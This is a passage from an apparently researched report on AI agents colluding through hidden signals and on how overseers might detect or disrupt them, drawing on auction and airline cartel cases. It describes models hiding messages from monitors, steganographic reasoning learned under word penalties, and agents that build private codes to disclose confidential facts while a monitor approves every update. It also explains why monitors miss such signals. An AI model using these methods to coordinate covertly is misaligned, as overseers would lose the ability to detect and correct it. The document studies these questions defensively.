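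A hidden message is useful only if the partner can read it, and models differ widely in this ability. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 158 texts, each with a hidden message, and told them the general encoding rule. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. The comparison favored Gemini, which had written 153 of the texts. The other two models' low scores also partly reflected the instructions they were given. On a sample of 72 Gemini texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 5 messages with the original instructions and 57 once the researchers explained where in the text to look.

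The rule left open exactly how the message should appear in the text. Of 7,200 responses, 706 contained the message in a form the instructions did not specify, and Gemini wrote 675 of them. One Gemini model could evidently follow another's interpretation of a loose rule when other models could not, partly by guessing. When Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden message, Gemini still reported the original in 44 of 58 cases and the altered version in only four. A monitor built on a different model could therefore miss a message that the partner can recover, even if it is given the general rule.

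### Does hidden signaling arise without instructions?

The models in these tests were instructed to hide something. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) studied whether training alone can produce hidden signals. They rewarded a small language model for solving problems and penalized it whenever its written reasoning contained certain words it would normally need. In successful runs, the model replaced the forbidden words with substitutes and went on reasoning as before.

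The substitutes carried information. In one task, the model tracked a coin through a series of flips and got 98 percent of the answers right. When the researchers inserted a fixed substitute at the start of its reasoning that no longer matched the true state of the coin, accuracy fell to about 55 percent, close to chance. In another task, where the forbidden words were people's names, the model also learned to disguise names that had never been penalized.

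This experiment shows that a penalty on visible wording can teach a model to hide information, but it does not demonstrate collusion. The model was leaving notes for itself, and the monitor simply searched for forbidden strings. However, Mathew and colleagues, whose work Ghanem cites, found that hidden collusion between language models can emerge when their rewards are badly specified.

### What strangers lack

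The detection bound applies to the partner as well as the monitor. A partner that knew no more than the monitor would also need thousands of messages to notice that an agent writes "Hello" slightly too often. The partner can recognize a short signal that the monitor can't detect only if it knows something the monitor doesn't.

In Cachin's model, this is the secret key. Suppose a key lets two agents predict ten of each other's choices, which look like coin tosses to everyone else. A stranger would make all ten choices correctly only one time in 1,024, so the partner can be confident after a single exchange. For the monitor, d is zero. Such a scheme works only if ordinary messages already contain that much random variation. Cachin remarks that a random string of characters hides a message perfectly, but that no warden would let prisoners send one.

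Two agents that have never met share no secret key. The hints that Kaushik and colleagues observed in their simulated work channel did not rely on a secret, so the schemers needed several rounds of them, and a monitor could in principle have understood them too. Lacking a shared key makes hiding a signal harder but not impossible, because *Public Key Steganography* proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that two parties can establish a key through messages that no efficient monitor can tell from ordinary ones.

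### What shared training might supply

Agents may also make the same choice without any agreement, because the same option stands out to both. Two people who must each name a number from 1 to 100, and win only if they match, often say 1, 50 or 100. Economists call such options focal points. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions of this kind. They measured agreement by the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer:

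index = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose answer j. If six of ten players say 50, three say 1 and one says 100, the index is (30 + 6 + 0)/90 = 0.4. Random choices among 100 numbers would give about 0.01.

The models often agreed with one another at least as well as people did, although people did clearly better on one set of questions where the obvious answer depended on culture. Longer reasoning did not help the models agree. Models from the same family agreed substantially more, because their answers varied less. Copies of a model might therefore settle on the same recognition signal without discussing it.

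Identical weights (the values a model learns in training) might supply even more. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those sequences also came to favor owls. An earlier summary, *Subliminal Learning*, reports that this happened only when teacher and student shared the same base model. The sequences seem to have contained a pattern that affected only models of the same origin.

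It is unclear how far this result applies to handshakes, because the student had to be trained on the numbers, whereas an agent in a handshake has to recognize a signal by reading it. Nature Asia reports that the mechanism is unknown and that the traits tested were simple. The effect may also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it depends on the settings of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights, and that it disappears when the whole model is trained.

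Anyone who has a copy of a model also has access to what its copies have in common. An overseer who runs the agents can ask another copy which signal it would choose, or use a copy as a monitor. Shared weights therefore work as a secret only against an overseer who doesn't have them, such as the operator of a marketplace where other companies' agents trade.

### A history together as a secret

Agents that work together repeatedly can build up private knowledge. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Despite Instructions* with pairs of language models that had no code, no shared memory and no chance to negotiate. In a simulated security incident, one agent knew which of four network connections was malicious and had orders to keep this confidential. It wrote an update about a public report, and a second agent then chose a connection to block. Both scored only if the choice was right,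 and the score was the only feedback the second agent got. A monitor read each update and could reject it.

At first, the receiver did no better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents chose correctly 98.8 percent of the time, and the monitor approved every final update. The receiver had learned which small differences in its partner's wording went with which connection. When Dineen and colleagues showed the same updates to a receiver without that history, it was right only 26 percent of the time. Giving it just the eight most recent rounds restored accuracy to about 96 percent.

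Nobody had told these agents to communicate secretly, and the sender had been told not to disclose what it knew, but the score rewarded disclosure. With Sol as the receiver in every game, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded as a sender in all ten games and Claude Opus 5 in three. GPT-5.6 Luna's updates conveyed nothing, and the monitor rejected nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's final updates.

Shared expectations sometimes helped the agents communicate from the start. In a simpler version with ready-made messages that had a natural order, senders and receivers independently favored the same meanings, so a receiver could interpret every message correctly before the first round. The expectations helped little with other kinds of message. When the researchers assigned meanings that contradicted the expectations, the receiver at first got every message wrong.

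These agents were passing on a fact, but the same process could turn an ordinary phrase into a signal that agents who meet often use to recognize each other. It would not help two strangers, who have no shared history. An overseer who keeps complete logs can also see that history. In the version with ready-made messages, Dineen and colleagues used the final messages and the true answers to work out a code, which decoded messages from round four more accurately than the receiver had at the time. The monitor in the security game failed partly because it judged each update in isolation.

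### Looking for the signal by trial and error

An overseer who can run an agent in a test could try openings until one changes how the agent behaves. This works well when there are few possible openings. For example, the evolved prisoner's dilemma strategy that opens with cooperate, cooperate, defect has only two moves to choose from each round, so its three-move signal is one of eight possible sequences.

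The number of possible signals grows quickly with their length. If an agent has 20 possible actions, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 four-step sequences and 25.6 billion eight-step sequences. An overseer trying four-step sequences at random would have about a 6 percent chance of hitting the right one after 10,000 attempts, and would need about 111,000 attempts for an even chance. A simulated game may run through that many in minutes, but if each attempt with a language model agent takes one minute, trying every four-step sequence once takes 111 days.

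Some handshakes would be easier to find. If the agent's behavior changes a little after each correct step, the overseer can find the steps one at a time, with at most 20 attempts for each and 80 in total. The hints in Kaushik and colleagues' work channel developed gradually in this way. The overseer can also replay openings from recorded encounters instead of inventing them. If the logs contain 3,000 different openings, the search shrinks from 160,000 attempts to 3,000. Replaying fails if the signal depends on a key and changes every time, or if the agent responds only in a situation the test doesn't reproduce.

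### Rare colluders and many false alarms

The earlier example of rare colluders assumed a monitor that caught nine in ten of them at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Monitors do much worse on improvised handshakes. Suppose 10,000 pairs of agents work on a platform and 10 of them collude. If a monitor catches 30 percent of colluding pairs at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, in line with what Kaushik and colleagues measured, it raises

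10 × 0.30 = 3 true alarms and 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false ones.

Fewer than 1 alarm in 150 is correct. If each investigation takes two hours, the overseer spends about 1,000 hours to find three colluding pairs and misses the other seven. The calculation also understates the false alarms, because it applies to pairs a false positive rate that Kaushik and colleagues measured for single agents. If an alarm about either member counts against the pair, and the two alarms are independent, the monitor would flag about 970 innocent pairs.

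For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.03 percent while the monitor still caught as many colluders. A second, independent monitor with the same error rates would reduce the false alarms from 500 to 25, but it would confirm only about one of the three colluding pairs. In practice, the second monitor would probably help less, because an innocent pair with an unusual style may look suspicious to both.

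The same monitor is much more useful when collusion is common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs colluded, it would raise 300 true alarms and 450 false ones. The alarms might then show that the platform had a serious problem, even though most of the flagged pairs would not be colluding.

### Deniability

Like the cops in the points game, a monitor may fully understand a hint and still lack grounds to act. Kaushik and colleagues use the term "Blackstone band" for the range of messages clear enough for a partner to act on but not for a monitor to. The name comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

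The range can be very wide. Suppose an agent looking for a partner thinks a colleague has a 1 in 10 chance of being one, or odds of 1 to 9. With payoffs like those in the points game, it should act once the probability exceeds 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. A remark that a partner is 2.25 times as likely to make as a non-partner is enough. The overseer of the 10,000 pairs starts from odds of 1 to 999 that a given pair is colluding. If it follows Blackstone and wants ten correct accusations for every wrong one, it needs evidence that is 9,990 times as likely under collusion as under innocence.

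Now suppose one of the agents writes that "two of us should handle the access keys", and that colluders are 50 times as likely to write this as innocent engineers. The partner can then be about 85 percent sure that it has found another colluder. For the overseer, who understood the sentence equally well, the probability of collusion is still below 5 percent. Reading the message more skillfully can't close this gap, but evidence from outside the conversation, such as a customer's losses whenever the same two agents work together, could raise the odds much further.

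## What can disrupt a handshake, and at what cost?

Even if overseers can't pick out a few colluders among thousands of honest agents, they can make handshakes harder for all agents to use. They can restrict the signals that agents send, keep agents from recognizing one another, reduce the rewards for favoritism, or change how the agents learn. Each measure also hinders honest agents, which need many of the same messages, memories and partners.

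### Restricting the signal

A message with fixed fields leaves less room for an arbitrary signal than free text does. Regulators have tried limiting human firms to such messages. In 1994, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began to auction radio licenses, selling many at once over a series of rounds. After each round, it published every bid and the bidder's name. Cramton and Schwartz's *Collusive Bidding* (2000) explains that this openness let bidders send messages to their rivals.

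In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) studied an auction of 1,479 licenses that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Bidders could enter any whole number above the minimum. Because bids were often in the millions of dollars, bidders could put a message in the last three digits at almost no cost.

Two phone companies, USWest and McLeod, both wanted Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid of $287,000 for 35 rounds. The last three digits matched Rochester's market number, so McLeod could see that the bid was punishment for competing there. McLeod had to offer $345,000 to get Waterloo back. When it bid on Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, where McLeod had also been winning, and McLeod then gave up Rochester.

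From its sixteenth auction on, the FCC took away bidders' coded signal by making them choose each bid from a menu, usually of nine amounts. The code was not strictly a handshake, because everyone knew who had bid and the code identified a market rather than a partner, but the case shows what can happen when an overseer removes a signal. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) compares bidding before and after the change.

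| Auction | Bid amounts | Bidders' names | Bids at the minimum | Bids more than 5 percent above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | any | public | 51.3 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | menu | public | 98.9 percent | 1.0 percent |
| AWS-1, 2006 | menu | public | 98.5 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | menu | hidden | 99.97 percent | 0.03 percent |

Bidders limited to a menu of nine amounts can still, in principle, send a code. Three bids allow 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations, enough to name any of the 493 markets in the 1996 auction. But the largest amounts were typically 80 to 90 percent above the standing bid, and a bidder that used them as a code might have to pay them. It would also attract attention, because nearly everyone else bid the minimum. The menu also prevented bidders from typing an extra zero by mistake, as had sometimes happened before.

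The menu didn't stop bidders from punishing one another. Even in the 1996 auction, some had done so without a code. When NextWave outbid NorthCoast in Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast responded by outbidding NextWave in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had led for about 100 rounds. The timing made the reason clear, and NextWave left Canton to NorthCoast. Cramton and Schwartz found 37 episodes of punishment in the auction, with or without codes. Bidders got the license they wanted in 12 of the 23 with codes and in 7 of the 14 without. The comparison is rough, because codes were easier to find and the economists left out some uncoded cases that worked at once. Still, it suggests that codes were convenient but not necessary.

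### Fields that nobody else needs

Restricting messages to fixed fields is not enough to prevent signaling if some of the fields serve no other purpose. By the late 1980s, US airlines were sending their fares as structured data to a company they jointly owned, which passed them to the other airlines and to travel agents' reservation systems. A fare could include footnote codes and the dates when it would go on sale and end. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), airlines used these fields to negotiate. One would announce a higher fare for a future date and wait to see whether the others filed the same fare and date. If they didn't, it could postpone or withdraw the increase before losing any passengers.

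In April 1989, American Airlines offered a discount on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended it to all of its own flights on that route. American then filed the same fares, with the same footnote code and end date, between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs. A Delta employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta cut its discount back to two flights, and American withdrew the Dallas–Atlanta fares before their end date. Many travelers then paid up to $138 more for a round trip between Dallas and Chicago.

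The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that investigators estimated the overcharge at up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992. The airlines settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement banned future sale dates, empty or duplicate footnotes, and fare codes that conveyed anything other than the ticket's type and conditions. Airlines could still discuss joint fares with each other and give a sale's end date if they advertised it to the public. The Department of Justice argued that passengers would lose little, because the ticket dates in the system were wrong 54 percent of the time.

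An overseer of software agents could ask in the same way whether anyone outside the conversation uses a given field. Two code-reviewing agents might need only a verdict, a line number and a reason from a list. Limiting messages to those fields would have prevented most of the hints that Gemini's schemers exchanged in Kaushik and colleagues' work channel, but also the technical discussion around them. A reviewer that finds a problem not on the list can't explain it. And if eight reasons fit equally well each time, an agent can still send any of 8³ = 512 signals over three reviews.

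### Rewriting messages

When agents need free text, a neutral model can reword each message before delivering it. In theory this works well against signals that lie in the wording. Suppose innocent agents open half their messages with "Hello" and half with "Hi", while colluders always write "Hello". After five messages that open with "Hello", a colluder can be fairly confident that the sender is also a colluder, since an innocent agent would produce that run only 3 percent of the time. If a rewriter picks the greeting at random in 90 percent of messages and leaves it alone in the rest, colluders' messages arrive with "Hello" 55 percent of the time. A colluder then needs about 1,100 messages to limit the chance of mistaking an innocent agent for a colluder, or a colluder for an innocent agent, to 5 percent each.

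Rose and colleagues cite tests by Motwani and colleagues and by Mathew and colleagues in which defenses of this kind failed against signals designed to read like ordinary language. In Mathew and colleagues' experiments, rewriting did not always stop hidden signaling that had emerged in training.

A faithful rewriter has to keep a message's meaning, including any signal in that meaning. If one agent writes "two of us should handle the access keys", the rewriter might deliver "access keys need two people", which still contains the hint. Rewriting also has no effect on signals in actions, such as a cooperate-defect opening or NorthCoast's bid on Harrisburg.

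Rewriting messages to disrupt a handshake does more harm when exact wording matters. Rewriting a greeting is harmless, but a coding agent needs file names, numbers and error messages to arrive unchanged. If the overseer exempts these details from rewriting, agents can move their signals into them. Rewriting also takes extra computation for every message and occasionally introduces mistakes.

### Hiding and shuffling partners

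A bidder that doesn't know who outbid it can't reliably retaliate. The FCC therefore hid bidders' names until the end of the 700 MHz auction in 2008. Bajari and Yeo searched for cases in which a bidder lost its lead on one license and promptly bid on another that its rival was winning. By their strictest criteria, they found 17 cases in 2008, about 5 per 10,000 bids, compared with 38 in the 2006 auction, about 23 per 10,000. Some of the 17 may be coincidences, since the bidders couldn't see whom they were punishing. By the loosest criteria, the number of cases fell proportionally less, from 317 in 2006 to 275 in 2008. The two auctions also sold different licenses, and Bajari and Yeo don't regard the comparison as conclusive.

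Anonymity has drawbacks for honest bidders. The phone company MetroPCS objected that small firms need to know who else is bidding so they can reassure their lenders about what a license is worth. Cramton, who had helped document the code bidding, argued on behalf of AT&T that hiding bidders' names would make the auction less efficient.

Hiding learning agents' names from one another may prevent simple favoritism, but it may also give them a reason to develop a handshake. Agents that can see each other's names may not need a recognition signal, as Cao and colleagues suspected of their negotiators.

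Overseers can also shuffle the partners. In a group of 100 agents matched at random, a given pair meets about once in 99 rounds. The pairs in Dineen and colleagues' security game needed 60 rounds together to perfect a private code, which would take nearly 6,000 rounds in such a group. Random matching works against these two-agent codes, but it may help a code spread to the whole population, as free mixing did in Baronchelli's naming game. Shuffling also breaks up teams that work well together for honest reasons.

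### Memory, different models and noise

Without memory, agents can't build up a convention or punish a partner for breaking one. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs made little more than competitive profits when they had no memory. Resets have to be thorough, because eight recent rounds were enough to restore nearly all of a receiver's accuracy in Dineen and colleagues' experiment. Even thorough resets don't prevent improvised hints like those of Gemini's schemers, which had no memories of earlier trials. A reset also makes an agent forget which partners make mistakes and what it has learned about the job.

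An overseer who needs one agent to check another can build them on different models. Such agents are less likely to share arbitrary conventions, but misunderstandings between them can also harm honest teamwork, as happened in the card game Hanabi. Language models have English in common, so their teamwork would probably suffer much less than the Hanabi players' did, but that shared language might still let them understand each other's hints.

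Noise can corrupt a handshake made of moves. If each move has a 10 percent chance of flipping to its opposite, two agents complete a three-move opening without an error only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53 percent of the time. They can compensate by repeating each move three times and taking the majority. This cuts the error rate for each intended move to 2.8 percent and lets the opening succeed in 84 percent of matches, but the opening then takes nine moves instead of three. The Southampton team used more sophisticated codes for the same reason.

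Random errors also hurt honest agents. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, until another error breaks the pattern. Few hospitals would want their delivery robots to make random mistakes to prevent collusion that may not be happening.

### Decoy partners

A decoy gives the signal on the overseer's behalf and then defects, as a mimic does. The number of decoys an overseer needs depends on how handshakers react to betrayal. In the 200-round prisoner's dilemma, a handshaker that meets another handshaker scores 394 points more than a constant defector would. Against a decoy, a handshaker that retaliates after one betrayal scores 201, only 3 points less than the 204 a constant defector would score, so the overseer would need about 131 decoys per handshaker to cancel the advantage. A handshaker that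 keeps cooperating after the opening even when betrayed, as Knight and colleagues' "Handshake" strategy does, scores only 4 against a decoy, so about two decoys per handshaker are enough.

Decoys are probably more useful as a test than as a deterrent, because an agent that behaves differently after the signal reveals that it recognizes the handshake. The overseer first has to know the signal, or replay openings from the logs until one changes the agent's behavior. A decoy that betrays its partner during real work can also harm the customer, for example by approving faulty code to see whether the other reviewer approves it too. Overseers can avoid this by using simulated tasks, if the agents can't tell them from real ones.

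### Making collusion less profitable

Penalties can work even if nobody finds the signal, as long as the harm is visible in the results. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of language model agents running firms in a simulated market. Each firm repeatedly chose how much of several products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Earlier work had found that such agents divide the market by specializing in different products, even when they can't talk to each other.

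The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents simply pursued profit. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion. In the third, one program checked the public market results for signs of collusion, and another applied penalties from a published list and kept a permanent record of each case. Neither program changed the agents' decisions directly.

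Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of the simulations without rules (45 runs) and 5.6 percent of those with enforced penalties (5 runs). The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement, so merely telling agents not to collude will probably do little when collusion is profitable.

This was tacit market division, not a handshake, but the same approach could work against a handshake that leaves similar traces. It could also punish honest firms. If one firm makes tables cheaply and the other makes chairs cheaply, each may specialize without colluding, and a penalty for specialization would make both products more expensive.

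Penalties based on suspicion are harder to get right. In the earlier auction example, each member of the ring wins half the items and pays 60 for something worth 100, so it gains about 20 per auction on average. If a monitor catches each colluder 30 percent of the time, the penalty must exceed 20/0.3 ≈ 67 to make collusion unprofitable. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, an honest bidder would lose 0.05 × 67 ≈ 3.3 per auction, which could easily exceed its profit when competition is close. Penalties can also fail to reach the right party. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that agents can change identities, and an agent that returns under a new name is no longer linked to its record.

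Overseers can instead make it harder for colluders to punish one another. *Preventing Collusion between Firms in Auctions* (Salmon, 2003) gives an example with two items. Bidder A values each at $100 and bidder B values each at $80. If they compete, A wins both at $80 each and gains $40. If they take one item each for $1, A gains $99 and B gains $79. This split is stable in an open auction because B can respond to a bid on its item by pushing both prices up to $80. In a sealed-bid auction, A can secretly bid $1 on one item and $2 on the other, win both, and gain $197 before B can react.

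Sealed bids have drawbacks. Many economists favor open auctions because they are easy to bid in and good at getting items to the people who value them most. Sealed bids also don't help prevent collusion if the bidders will meet again. Salmon, a former FCC economist, concludes that firms that collude in most of their dealings will also collude in an auction, whatever its design.

More competition, where it is available, may be the remedy with the fewest drawbacks. Six bidders regularly sent signals in the 1996 auction, and together they won about 40 percent of the spectrum. On two of the three groups of licenses, they paid $2.50 per resident covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. On the third group, where competition was strongest, both paid about the same. Cramton and Schwartz take this as a sign that competition protects against signaling, although the six still paid somewhat less on that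 group once the economists adjusted for differences between markets.

### Reporting by other agents

Other participants can help disrupt a handshake if they have both evidence and a reason to come forward. Mercury, one of the six, used coded bids to drive High Plains out of the bidding for Lubbock, Texas. High Plains had lost a license it wanted and could cite bids that anyone could check, so it asked the FCC to disqualify Mercury.

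The honest agents in Kaushik and colleagues' work channel never accused anyone. Their evidence consisted of remarks that an innocent engineer might also have made, and they lost nothing by staying silent. On OpenAI's message board, most of the agents that could have reported the attack joined it.

Competition authorities give cartel members a reason to report by sparing the first one to confess from penalties. A similar reward for agents could make colluders less able to rely on each other, since either might gain by reporting the other. It could also teach agents to accuse innocent rivals, so someone would have to check the reports.

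### Can the training methods leave the games?

Mixed-play and Rational Policy Gradient reduced sabotage in games by changing the partners an agent met in training, and Other-Play removed some private conventions by shuffling equivalent options. All three depend on knowledge or control that developers of deployed agents often lack. Mixed-play requires a developer to run both agents, as Sarkar and colleagues did, because it switches them in the middle of a game. Other-Play needs a list of interchangeable options, which in Hanabi are the five colors, but nobody has a complete list of interchangeable English phrases.

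A developer controls both sides when copies of its own model work together, as nearly all the agents on OpenAI's message board did. It could replace partners at random during training tasks, so that a familiar phrase no longer shows who will read the next message. This might keep fixed signals from forming, but agents could still improvise hints from what they know about language and the task. Two competing suppliers that train their agents separately would have to cooperate to use this method.

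The reward is a more basic obstacle. In Overcooked, training agents to score well with every partner works against sabotage. But a bidding ring raises its members' scores, so more training on the same reward would strengthen the ring. A supplier that profits from the ring has little reason to change the reward unless a customer or regulator insists.

### Do agents adapt?

Language models have adapted to penalties on wording and to the loss of a shared memory. In tests, Skaf and colleagues' model found substitutes for forbidden words, and two of the three models in Kaushik and colleagues' points game learned to write vaguer messages when a cop deducted points for clear ones. In deployment, OpenAI's agents set up a new message board within two days of the company erasing the old one. These cases are weaker evidence of how agents would respond to anonymous matching or decoys. Agents might also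 adapt to enforced market rules if they had long enough to learn what the program checks for.

Human firms sometimes adapted before the rules changed. AT&T used a coded bid early in the 1996 auction but stopped using codes when it punished rivals later, possibly to avoid the FCC's attention.

The airlines' settlement had left travel dates in place because passengers need them. In 2002, American published a fare with stricter advance-purchase requirements that applied only to travel from a future date. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004), the date meant little to passengers but reduced American's risk of losing them to airlines that hadn't adopted the stricter terms. American paid $3 million and agreed not to use travel dates when starting or matching a fare increase. In a statement in Breaking Travel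 News' *American Settles Consent Decree Dispute*, the airline called the matter a technical dispute and admitted no wrongdoing.

The 1994 settlement banned a list of fields and also prohibited airlines from spreading "any other information" about fares they were planning, so the government could object to a new use of a permitted field. A rule that broad covers substitutes nobody has thought of yet, but someone has to decide in each case whether a date is meant to inform passengers or competitors.
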